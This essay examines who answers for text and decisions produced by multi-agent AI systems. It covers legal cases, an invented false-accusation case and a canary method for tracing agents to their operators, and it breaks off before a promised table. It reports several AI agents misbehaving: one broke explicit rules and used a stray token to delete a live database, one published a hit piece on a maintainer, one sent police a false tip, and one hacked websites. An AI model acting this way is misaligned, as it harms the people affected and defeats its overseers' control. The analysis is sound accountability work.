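# Who is responsible for what organisations of AI agents write and decide

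## What agent organisations are and what it means to be responsible for their work

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it plan a step, act through tools such as a web search, observe the result and repeat. An agent organisation is a group of such agents with different roles that exchange messages and work towards a common goal. Companies use them to research questions, write software and draft documents. They produce a composed output, meaning a text or decision that is assembled from the work of several agents and that no single person wrote.

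When such a text contains a falsehood, or such a decision does harm, somebody has to explain it, correct it and perhaps pay for the damage. Who that should be is unsettled. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) names three candidates (the agent's owner, the user whose request prompted it to act, and the organisation that deployed it) but leaves the choice between them open. The question arises even when agents only write, because a false sentence in a report can lose a firm its customers.

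### How several agents produce one text

The Research feature of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, works this way. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the steps. A user's question goes to an orchestrator, the agent that splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents. The orchestrator drafts a plan and saves it to memory, because the software cuts off the oldest material once a session grows too long. It then starts several sub-agents, typically three to five, which research different parts of the question at the same time and send back condensed findings. The orchestrator combines these, starts more sub-agents if something is missing, and writes the report. Finally, a citation agent matches the report's claims to places in the sources. Anthropic chose this design because it outperformed a single agent on the company's own research tests.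 Other designs divide the work differently, for instance between a planner, an executor and a critic.

A handoff occurs when one agent passes instructions or results to another. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes agents that translate a branch of mathematical physics into proofs a computer can check. In its handoffs, the orchestrator sets a sub-agent's role, instructions, background notes, files and model, and the sub-agent cannot see the orchestrator's conversation. The notes may include a list of statements known to be false or a memo from an earlier scouting agent. If the orchestrator leaves out a warning, the sub-agent does not receive it, and if the memo contains a mistake, the sub-agent may take it as established.

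Agents can make mistakes when the instructions they receive are vague or incomplete. Anthropic's early orchestrators gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent then looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes a subtler case. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate summary that leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent fills in these details with the usual assumptions about executives and buys a business-class fare from the wrong city. If the chatbot had passed on a form with those fields empty, the booking agent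 would have stopped to ask.

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) explains that in designs with an orchestrator, the sub-agents do not communicate with one another. Everything therefore passes through the orchestrator, which partly resembles a manager. According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), the orchestrator has nominal authority but little sight of how its sub-agents reach their results, while each sub-agent controls its own work but lacks the wider context. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists who answers for the orchestrator among its open problems.

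Agent organisations of this kind are still less common than the attention to them suggests. Reid and colleagues concluded from consultations with industry that few companies were deliberately connecting agents to one another in mid-2026. The exception was programming, where one agent routinely starts others to handle parts of a job. More often, a company had several separate agents that interacted only through shared documents, calendars or code.

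### Developer, operator and human director

An agent organisation has a developer, an operator and a human director. The developer, which EU law calls the "provider", is the company that trains the model or builds the agent. An agent consists of a model and the software around it, and different companies may supply each. Developers of leading models usually publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities, tests and risks. The operator, which EU law calls the "deployer", is the person or company that sets up and runs the agents. The human director is the person who gives the agent organisation its task and may approve or sign the result.

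*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, matches each actor to the evidence others can use to call it to account. For the company that builds the application, this evidence is logs, records of where information came from and the reasons behind the design. For the organisation that deploys it, the evidence is its policies, allocation of roles and audit trails. In the framework, the people who rely on the output, or suffer from it, are the forum to which the others answer. No single actor has a complete view of the system.

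One company can be developer, operator and director at once. On July 18, 2026 the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had trained the model, was running it and had chosen the task. A single agent acted here, so this was not the work of an agent organisation. The police and the victims' families do not have to choose between developer, operator and director when all three are the same company, but the company still has to ask which employees decided what. With the Research feature, Anthropic is developer and operator, while the user who types the question is the human director. When a firm licenses a model from one company and has its own staff set tasks for the agents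 it builds, there are at least two organisations and one individual to consider.

### Who governs the agents

How much each of these parties can see and control depends on whose agents take part. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum set of common rules that bind any two interacting agents.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent. For example, a company may have authority over all the agents on its IT help desk, which sort requests, route them to the right team and reset passwords. If the company rents the underlying model from a vendor, Reid and colleagues still count this as singular governance, and treat the company and vendor as jointly deploying one agent.

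Under *federated governance*, several organisations bring their own agents into a shared environment with shared rules, which they agree among themselves or accept from a platform. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems and is routine because an international framework covers both. Each organisation can correct its own agents but relies on the agreement for correcting the others.

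In *open environments*, nobody governs the whole system. Agents deal with unknown counterparties on the internet, so it is sensible for them to start from distrust. Whatever order exists comes from standards that participants adopt voluntarily.

Where an organisation deploys its agents determines its tier, but it can misjudge which tier it is in. For example, a business may treat its customer service agents as a closed system under its control. Once a customer sends their own agent to deal with those agents, the system includes an agent that the business does not govern, and failures from the other two tiers become possible.

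### An invented case: the false accusation

The following case and the companies in it are invented. A research firm sells background reports on suppliers. A client wants to know whether it can safely sign a contract with Corvane Freight, a haulier with a clean record. An employee of the research firm, the human director, gives the task to the firm's agent organisation. The firm is the operator because it set up and runs the agents. The developer is the company that licenses the model to the firm.

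The orchestrator starts two search agents, both running on that supplier's model. Each finds a court judgment against Corvane Freight Services, an unrelated company that took deposits for deliveries it never made. Each returns a note saying that the judgment is "probably" connected with Corvane Freight. The drafting agent receives two notes that agree and states as fact that Corvane Freight defrauded its customers. The checking agent compares the draft with the notes, finds no contradiction and passes it. The human director skims the report and signs it. The client then signs with somebody else instead of Corvane Freight.

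A recent court case closely parallels the confusion at the start of this chain. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that a Munich court found Google's AI-generated summaries had falsely linked two local publishers to scams. Google contests the ruling. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) uses the term "entity conflation" for this mechanism, in which facts that are true of one party are attached to another. The error is hard to catch because the facts are accurate and only the name attached to them is wrong.

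Both search agents could also realistically make the same mistake. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Those were different models. There is even less reason to treat agents that share one model as independent, so the second note about Corvane Freight is weaker confirmation than it appears.

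Agents also do not reliably correct an error once it has spread among them. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace, one agent referred in mid-2025 to a nonexistent contact list of 93 people. Another agent created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list, while humans repeatedly told them it did not exist.

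The Corvane case belongs to the singular tier because the research firm governs every agent in it. No outside agent interfered, and the firm could have changed any part of the arrangement. If it is hard to say who should be held responsible in this case, it will be at least as hard in the other two tiers.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Part of the difficulty is the word "responsible". In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) analyse the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", and they first ask for precision about O. In the Corvane case, the false sentence in the draft, the decision to sign and the lost contract are separate occurrences, and someone may be responsible for one but not the others. Porter and colleagues also distinguish four senses of "is responsible for", adapted from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

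*Causal responsibility* means being a cause of the outcome, though not necessarily the only or the main one. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether something was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. Suppose either of the two search agents' wrong notes would have been enough to get the accusation into the draft. Neither note was then necessary, so a simpler test, based on whether the outcome would have happened anyway, would clear both. Under Porter and colleagues' test, both notes count as causes, because each belongs to a set of conditions that would have been sufficient without the other note. The director's signature is also a cause if the firm releases nothing unsigned. *Attribution* means establishing which agent, person or company caused an outcome or wrote a passage.

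*Role-responsibility* covers the tasks, moral duties and legal duties that come with a position. An AI agent can have tasks, such as checking a draft, but on this account it cannot have duties. Porter and colleagues also set standards for assigning a role fairly. The assignment should be clear, suit the context, demand effort in proportion to the need, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. A firm that expects its director to verify long reports in a few minutes each has assigned a role that is not achievable. Many roles around AI consist of human oversight, which requires that people can see, understand, stop and correct what a system does.

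*Moral responsibility* has two layers, attributability and blame. An outcome is attributable to a person who was a cause of it, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen what would follow. It is fair to ask that person for reasons, so answerability, the duty to explain and justify an outcome to others, belongs to this first layer. The person is to blame only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another. Porter and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a crewless ship that loses its link to the shore and collides with another vessel. The remote operator failed to send a command to change the ship's course, but no command could have got through, so that failure is not morally attributable to the operator. Failing to raise an alarm by other means might be.

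*Liability* is a legal duty to pay for or repair harm; in criminal law it exposes the wrongdoer to punishment. Porter and colleagues mainly describe liability in common-law systems, such as those of England, the United States and Australia. People seeking compensation in these systems usually claim negligence. They must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the duty covers that kind of harm. Strict liability, which applies to some claims over defective products, requires no proof of carelessness. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit. All of these apply only after harm has happened. If the director had caught a false accusation before signing, Corvane Freight would have had nothing to claim for.

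On this account, the senses of responsibility build on one another, because being a cause is necessary but not sufficient for either moral responsibility or liability. An investigator who traces the Corvane accusation to the search agents' notes has therefore answered only one of the four questions about responsibility. Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems are neither legal persons nor moral agents, because they cannot choose not to act as they do. On their view, the search agents therefore cannot take on the other kinds of responsibility. Most lawyers and philosophers share that position, though the framework takes it as a premise without proving it.

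### Many hands, diffusion and gaps

Three older ideas explain why responsibility in groups tends to slip away.

The *problem of many hands* arises when a collective can reasonably bear moral responsibility for an outcome but none of its individual members can. This definition comes from van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart's *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, as quoted in a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Human organisations soften the problem with a chain of command, which settles who bears final responsibility. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* finds no equivalent among agents. It adds that the human and agent versions of the problem compound each other, because an investigator must trace responsibility through designers and operators as well as orchestrators and sub-agents.

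*Diffusion of responsibility* is the finding from psychology that people are less likely to act when others could act instead. Unlike the problem of many hands, which concerns what people deserve, it describes how they behave. In John Darley and Bibb Latané's 1968 experiment, participants overheard what sounded like a seizure. Of those who believed that nobody else could hear it, 85% intervened, compared with 31% of those who believed that four others could. A director who signs quickly because a checking agent has already passed the text may be showing a similar effect, although participants in the experiment believed the other listeners were people.

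A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions for blame. Andreas Matthias coined the term in 2004. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) ties such gaps to a lack of control, because neither the developer nor the user who prompted an agent can predict what it will do. If such gaps exist, they leave nobody to hold to account, unlike cases of many hands, where there is still a collective.

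Too much responsibility can also fall on one person. A moral crumple zone is a human close to the machine who takes the blame for a failure of the whole system, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Porter and colleagues call the legal counterpart a "liability sink".

### Who should answer: the competing views

One view is that the research firm is responsible for the false accusation, because whoever runs AI agents is responsible for what the agents produce. A second is that the developer is responsible, because its model confused the two companies. A third is that a named person must direct the work, sign it and be responsible for what they sign.

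The remaining views involve the group. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* points out that "collective responsibility" can mean either responsibility spread over many individuals or responsibility that a collective agent bears itself. Those who use the first meaning would divide responsibility among everyone who contributed, in proportion to their part. Others hold that in some cases nobody is fully responsible, because no person had enough control or knowledge to deserve the blame. The last view is that the agent organisation itself should be held responsible, as a company is today.

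## The view that whoever runs the agents answers for them

On this view, the research firm must answer for the false accusation against Corvane Freight because the firm ran the agents that made it. Under vicarious liability, employers are already responsible for wrongs by their employees that they neither ordered nor knew about. Defenders of the view see no reason why an employer should escape that responsibility by replacing its staff with software.

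### Why the operator

Four facts about operators support the view. The operator chose the task, so nothing would have happened without the operator. It gave the agents the accounts, passwords and tools they use to affect outsiders, and so set a limit on the damage they could do. It benefits from their work, and a firm that profits from quick, cheap reports has a weak claim to make the people described in false ones bear the harm. It can also switch the agents off, and a duty to prevent harm is useful only if it falls on somebody able to act.

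This view also has a practical advantage. Corvane Freight can read the research firm's name on the report, but it cannot see which model the firm licenses, how many agents took part or what the orchestrator told them. If the firm answers to Corvane first, the firm can argue with its suppliers afterwards about who bears the cost.

The consultant Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes a case in which an agent's access mattered more than its instructions. In late April 2026 a coding agent was working in a test environment at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. When it ran into a problem with its credentials, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. The deletion also destroyed the backups, and the whole incident took about nine seconds. The agent broke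 the explicit safety rules PocketOS had given it, but it used only the access available to it.

An operator can therefore prevent a good deal of harm by keeping such tokens away from the model, even without understanding the model itself. But other companies besides PocketOS were involved. Cursor had built the agent, Anthropic had trained the model inside it, and the cloud provider's platform carried out an order to destroy live data without requiring confirmation.

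The main difficulty for this view is that operators control the task and what the agents can access, but they did not train the model, usually cannot find out why it made a mistake such as confusing two companies, and may have relied on what the vendor told them. A defender can reply that employers cannot see into their employees' heads either, but still decide what work to hand over and what to check. That reply seems right for a research firm, but less convincing for a hobbyist or for a shop whose accounting software came with an agent already switched on. When agents from several organisations deal with one another, several parties run them, so the view also needs a rule for dividing responsibility between those parties.

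### Officials who refuse to blame the tool

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took this view at a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026. An interviewer had raised OpenAI's disclosure that one of its agents had hacked an Australian government website. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) quotes his reply. Ferguson promised to keep resisting the "anthropomorphizing of these tools". He said that in many cases companies had announced that their agents broke loose, and the audit trails then revealed that "they were instructed to go do things and they did it". He concluded that "the man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct."

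The claim about audit trails is too broad. The PocketOS agent broke its instructions. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent tasks, and the model itself came up with the one in which it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. A hammer can't do either, but the operator view doesn't depend on comparing agents to hammers. An employer is liable for a driver who ignores the company's speed policy, and an operator can likewise be responsible for an agent that departs from its instructions, because the operator put it to work.

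Ferguson also did not clearly choose the operator over the developer. Bolt takes him to mean the people who designed, instructed and deployed the tool, which covers both, and OpenAI was both in the incident Ferguson was asked about. But in September 2024, as Brinsa recounts, he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. He argued that a company whose tool also has legal uses should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer meant to do something illegal with it. Under that reasoning, an injured party would usually have to pursue the operator. The FTC withdrew its order against Rytr in December 2025, when Ferguson was chair.

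Ferguson's remarks indicate how the FTC may use its existing powers, but they are also not law, as Brinsa points out. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan reports that by early October the agency had opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He expects companies to need detailed logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and what limits they enforced.

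Criminal law fits this view less well. Zweifel-Keegan reports Senate testimony by the law professor Paul Ohm, who agrees that agents do not act independently of their creators but doubts that hacking statutes apply to them. The main federal statute requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer, and an operator whose agent broke in unprompted may not have intended to. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports similar doubts among experts as the White House relies on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe.

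Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority set out the operator's duties in more detail in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026. Under the framework, organisations should assess an agent's risks before deploying it and limit its tools and access accordingly. They should also make named people accountable for it, set points at which a human must approve what it does, test and monitor it, and tell its users what they are responsible for. The organisation stays accountable for its agents, though it may pass specific duties to model developers and other suppliers by contract. The framework is voluntary, so Corvane Freight could not sue under it, but a court might still consider such guidance when deciding what a careful operator would have done.

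### What California's AB 316 does

In California, neither operators nor developers of AI can defend themselves in a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. Section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, which Assembly Bill 316 added on January 1, 2026, denies that defence to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a statement by the bill's author, cites cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm as a reason for the law.

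The section does not create a new ground for suing. The injured party still has to prove an ordinary claim, such as negligence. Defendants keep their other defences, and may bring evidence that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that somebody else shares the blame (comparative fault).

Suppose Corvane Freight sued the research firm in California. AB 316 would bar the firm from arguing that it owed nothing because its agents had merged the two companies on their own. The firm could still argue that the client had already decided against Corvane for other reasons, or that the developer had sold it a defective model. If Corvane sued the developer too, the developer could not blame the model's autonomy either, but it could point to the firm's poor checking. AB 316 therefore does not settle whether the operator or the developer is responsible.

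An operator can still argue that it could not have foreseen what its agents would do. This comes close to the argument that the law forbids, but foreseeability depends on what a careful operator should have expected, however independently the system acted. In the Corvane case the argument would be weak, because language models are known to confuse similar names. An operator whose agents did something genuinely new would have a better chance.

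### The airline and its chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case, concerned a chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about the fares. It answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but a page it linked to said that the airline did not give the discount after travel. When Moffatt claimed the difference, Air Canada made an argument that this view rejects, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

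British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

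The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada offered little evidence about how its chatbot worked. The airline also plainly owed Moffatt a duty of care as a customer, whereas Corvane Freight has no dealings with the research firm. The publishers who took Google to court in Munich are closer to Corvane's position, because they complained about what a machine had told other people about them.

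### The Munich judgment against Google

LG München I (2026) is a judgment of the Munich Regional Court I, dated May 28, 2026 (case number 26 O 869/26). The claimants were a publishing house with twelve brands and one of its companies, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. On January 20, 2026, somebody searched for the publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's autocomplete suggested to people who typed in the name. An AI Overview, a summary written by Google's AI, appeared above the search results. PPC Land, a trade publication that reviewed the court's written reasons, reports that the summary began with "Yes" and described the publisher as "known for dubious business practices".

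According to the summary and a similar one six days later, the publisher lured customers into subscription traps and billed them after phone calls that had never taken place. It allegedly kept demanding money from people who had paid, withheld digital content they had bought, could not be reached by phone, and often changed its names and web addresses to avoid being identified. The summaries also linked it to other companies with which it had no connection.

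The publishers' lawyers complained to Google by letter and email on February 2. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they used. A search on February 10 still produced much the same text. Later summaries added a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company about which similar things were said.

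German law can hold a company responsible for online statements as either a *direct interferer* or an *indirect interferer*. A direct interferer makes the statement itself. An indirect interferer only passes on what others have written, and is liable only once somebody has notified it of an obvious violation. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that a search engine is normally an indirect interferer. Google argued that it was one because it merely displayed other people's information automatically, but the court classed it as a direct interferer.

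The first of the court's three reasons for treating the summary as Google's own words was that it was a new text. The summary answered the searcher's question with a "Yes", arranged the material under headings such as typical scams, and ended with advice on what to do, none of which came from the cited pages in that form. The court gave most weight to its second reason, that some of the claims appeared in no source. None of the linked pages connected the publisher with the other companies, and the article cited first, by a law firm, did not mention the publisher.

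The third reason was that the victims would otherwise have had no recourse. They could not sue the people who wrote the linked pages, because those people had never made the accusations. If Google only had to remove obvious violations, nobody would answer for a false statement that takes some work to disprove. The argument applies well beyond search engines, because composed outputs often contain sentences that no source and no human wrote, and whoever publishes them is the only party the victim can reach.

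Google also argued that informed users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered with a principle from German press law, which protects people against the impression a casual reader gets from a front page. Anyone who publishes a self-contained false statement remains liable for it, even if readers could have refuted it with some research. The summary could be understood on its own and gave no sign that it was unreliable, so users had no reason to look further. The court added that a summary would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if everybody had to check it link by link.

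Earlier rulings had spared search engines from reviewing content partly because they cannot investigate what strangers write on millions of pages. But here, the court said, Google only had to compare its own summary with its own sources, and it had failed to do that even after the publishers complained. The court left open whether Google must check before anyone complains.

The court refused the publishers' request to ban a statement about work with a debt collection agency, because it was not damaging enough to make Google prove it true and the publishers had not proved it false. It also refused to ban an accusation that readers might infer but that appeared in neither summary. Google has to pay 80% of the court costs and risks a fine of up to 250,000 euros each time it repeats one of the banned statements. The ruling is an interim injunction, an order to stop that German law grants without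 proof of carelessness. For the purpose of that order, it therefore settles whose statement the summary was, but it leaves open whether Google owes the publishers money.

Google said that it disagreed with the Munich ruling and planned to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital, while Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* entry lists the injunction as in force. Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took nearly the opposite view in a case about trademarks and unfair competition. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the Berlin judges thought users understand AI summaries as digests of other people's websites, and declined to treat them as the search engine's own commercial statements. The two rulings do not strictly contradict each other, because they rest on different areas of law, but the courts disagree about what an ordinary reader believes. Vetrugno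 lists rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm as agreeing with Munich, and the Hamm case may go on to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The Frankfurt court accepted such liability only in principle, because it found that the summary in its case was not false.

Google was both developer and operator, which makes the ruling an awkward fit for the operator view. The court held Google responsible because it had introduced the system and alone controlled the algorithms. A firm that licenses a model has also introduced a system, but it only partly controls the algorithms. The rest of the reasoning applies fairly well to a licensee, which also publishes a new text under its own name, can compare that text with the sources, and may be the only party a victim can find. But a court that gave the most weight to control of the algorithms could hold the developer responsible instead, and the Munich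 judges did not need to decide whether control mattered more than the other factors.

### The matplotlib case

Google was easy to find, but when an agent published an attack on a volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, in February 2026, nobody knew for days whose agent it was. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a charting library for the programming language Python. An account called MJ Rathbun had submitted a change meant to make some of the code faster. Shambaugh rejected it because the account's website identified the account as an AI agent and the project had reserved the task for humans. About 30 minutes later, according to DeepakNess, the account replied with a link to a blog post about Shambaugh's "gatekeeping behavior". The post was about 1,100 words long and accused him of prejudice.

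The hit piece did some damage. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, his series of posts on the affair, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent. A news outlet covering the story then attributed quotations to him that he had never written.

The public record shows the code request, the rejection, the attack and a later apology, all within 59 hours of continuous activity. The attack stayed online after the apology. The record does not show who ran the agent or which model wrote the post, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists both as unidentified.

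Everything else comes from a person who wrote to Shambaugh anonymously about six days after the attack and said they were the operator. They described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They said they had told it to find bugs, fix them and blog often about its work, and had otherwise sent it only short messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted, though one line of their statement says "I did tell it what to say", apparently with a "not" missing. They also said they had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

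The operator also published the agent's "soul" document, a text file that defines its character. The file describes the agent as a programming god that should have strong opinions and not back down when it is right, but must not be obnoxious or leak private information. The agent could edit the file, and the operator claimed not to know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh warns that the statement and the file may both be invented.

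He puts the odds that the agent acted without instruction or approval at 75%. The evidence for this is that the agent researched and wrote its posts too fast for a person, and that its style differs from the operator's. He gives 20% to an operator who ordered or approved the attack and 5% to a human pretending to be an agent. The programmer Willison (2026) also found it plausible that such an agent would make the attack on its own, but noted that a person could easily prompt one to do it while staying in full control.

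On the operator view, the operator answers for the attack whichever of these happened, though they are more to blame if they ordered it. Even if every word of the anonymous statement is true, the operator gave an agent a public blog, told it to publish often, declined to review what it wrote about real people and left it running for six days after the attack. They may not have foreseen this particular post, but they could have foreseen that an opinionated agent with nobody reading its drafts might publish something false or cruel about somebody.

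That was little use to Shambaugh, who had nobody to sue or ask for a correction. A rule that holds operators responsible protects people only if they can find the operator. The rule may also make operators harder to find, since those who expect to be held responsible have more reason to hide.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

The most direct remedy is a registered identity, comparable to a car's number plate. An agent would show an identifier to the websites and people it deals with, and a registry would link the identifier to whoever runs it. NIST, the US government's standards institute, began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The same month, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how to identify agents, decide what each may access and log their actions so that these can be traced to a person. The paper concentrates on agents that companies run on their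 own systems, which are the easier cases because a company wants to know what its own agents are doing. MJ Rathbun's operator would have had good reason not to register, or to register under a false name, unless websites turned unregistered agents away.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for tracing an agent to the account behind it without the operator's cooperation. It starts from the observation that the evidence is split between the victim and the vendor, the company that hosts the model. The victim sees what the agent does but cannot tell which account is behind it. The vendor has logs that tie every call to an account but cannot see what the agent does in the outside world. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, Hugging Face detected the attack and OpenAI separately noticed something odd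 in its own tests. Nobody knew whose agent it was until the two investigations connected.

The method uses a *canary*, a distinctive signal placed where the agent will read it, and it has four steps:

1. A victim reports the agent to an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. The authority places the canary in something the agent will read, for instance a reply to one of its messages.
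2. The authority notes when the agent read it and sends the canary and a narrow time window to each vendor taking part.
3. Each vendor searches the model calls logged in that window. The authority sees nothing of other customers' sessions.
4. The vendor ranks the sessions that match and finds the accounts behind them. It can then warn or suspend the account holder, or pass the result on for legal action.

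A *lexical* canary is an exact string, such as an unusual reference number in a support message. It is easy to search for, but an operator who wants to hide can remove the string by having another program reword all input before it reaches the model. For such operators, Chocron and colleagues designed *semantic* canaries, which are properties of the content, such as a caller's mood and choice of topic. These survive rewording, and trained classifiers can recognise them in the logs.

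One such property would identify nobody, since many callers are angry. The authority therefore draws a secret set of *k* properties from a list of *n* and includes them all. A session matches if the vendor detects at least *m* of the *k*. The operator can avoid a match by removing at least *k* − *m* + 1 of the chosen properties, but it doesn't know which they are, so to be certain it has to remove *n* − *m* + 1 of the *n*. With a list of 30, a secret set of 5 and a threshold of 4, removing any 2 of the chosen 5 is enough, but certainty requires removing 27 of the 30. Chocron and colleagues choose properties that the agent needs for its work, so removing them makes the agent do its job badly.

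Chocron and colleagues tested the method on agents that hold conversations, agents that read web pages and an agent that attacks practice websites. They generated 200,000 dialogues for the conversation tests and had a language model rewrite some of the user's messages to include 3, 5 or 9 of 30 possible writing patterns. They also built fifteen hacking challenges and used the attacking agent's success rate to measure how much evading detection would reduce its performance. Lexical canaries gave near-perfect detection when the operator was not trying to hide, and semantic canaries still worked against operators who were. They report that vendors could run the search at the scale of real services. However, the conversations were synthetic and the models in the conversation and hacking tests were small, so a trial on a large vendor's live traffic could still reveal problems.

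The method does not work on agents whose operators run the model on their own machines, which anyone can do if the model's weights are public. It depends on vendors that keep logs and search them honestly, and on an authority that can predict where the agent will look next. It identifies only an account, which may be stolen or in a false name. It also does not show which of an owner's agents made a mistake.

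The method might well have worked on MJ Rathbun. The agent read and answered comments in public, so an authority could have replied to it with a reference number. The reference number may not even have been necessary, because Chocron and colleagues accept any long enough text that is unique within the time window, and Shambaugh's message closing the request may have qualified. Switching between vendors would not have hidden the agent from a lexical canary, since the authority can ask all of them and one logged call is enough. But it could have weakened a semantic canary by spreading the signals over several companies' logs. All of this assumes that participating vendors ran the models and that the logs still existed.

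### The verdict on the Corvane report

The research firm can be identified without a canary because its name is on the report. On the operator view, the firm must answer to Corvane Freight because it decided to sell reports on suppliers, charged the client for this one, and designed an organisation in which a checking agent compared the draft with the notes but never opened the court judgment. The firm could have required an agent or an employee to confirm the company's registration number before it issued any report containing an accusation of fraud.

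Much of the Munich reasoning supports the same conclusion. The accusation is a new statement, because the court judgment concerns Corvane Freight Services and no source says that Corvane Freight defrauded anyone. The firm had the judgment and could have checked its report against it without contacting anybody. It could not argue that the client should have looked the judgment up, since the client was paying the firm to do that.

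The human director matters less on this view. The director acted for the firm, so the firm answers to Corvane for the director's careless signature just as it does for the agents, and what happens to the director is largely an internal matter. The developer also matters less. The firm may try to recover part of its loss under its contract with the developer, and Corvane may have a separate claim if the law treats the model as a defective product. But Corvane does not have to wait for the firm and the developer to agree on who was at fault.

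## The view that the developer must answer

The research firm could have checked its report on Corvane Freight, but only the developer could have changed the model's tendency to treat two companies with similar names as one. Supporters of this view conclude that the company that trained a model should bear the cost of harm caused by the model's own behaviour, whoever was running it.

### Why the developer

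A developer decides what data a model learns from, how long training lasts and which safeguards it has. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, the legal scholar Herbosch (2025) argues that developers are therefore best placed to prevent and correct faults, especially because AI systems are so complex that hardly anyone else can find the faults. An operator can forbid an action, as PocketOS did, but the agent may do it anyway. When a developer corrects the model, the correction reaches every operator at once.

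A developer with thousands of customers can also cover the cost of lawsuits over false reports by charging each customer slightly more. A small research firm that loses one such lawsuit bears the whole loss itself.

Many operators also could not pay for serious harm caused by their agents. A hobbyist, for example, could not compensate a company whose records their agent destroyed. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* questions whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should carry all the risks of systems that make increasingly important decisions.

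Developers can usually pay more in damages than others can, but their money is also limited. As Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains, once the possible harm exceeds everything a company could pay, any further increase in that harm doesn't affect the company's finances. The article proposes punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for cases where a system did modest harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) proposes compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI.

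### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

These arguments rest on the idea, from the economics of law, that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. That party will then take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. Herbosch calls the developer the "least cost avoider".

In an invented example, 200 research firms license the same model, and confused company names cause each firm 30,000 dollars of harm a year. The developer could spend 1 million dollars a year on extra training and testing to prevent 80% of this harm. Or each firm could spend 20,000 dollars a year checking every name by hand to prevent 90%. The table compares the two options for this model and for one that only 20 firms use.

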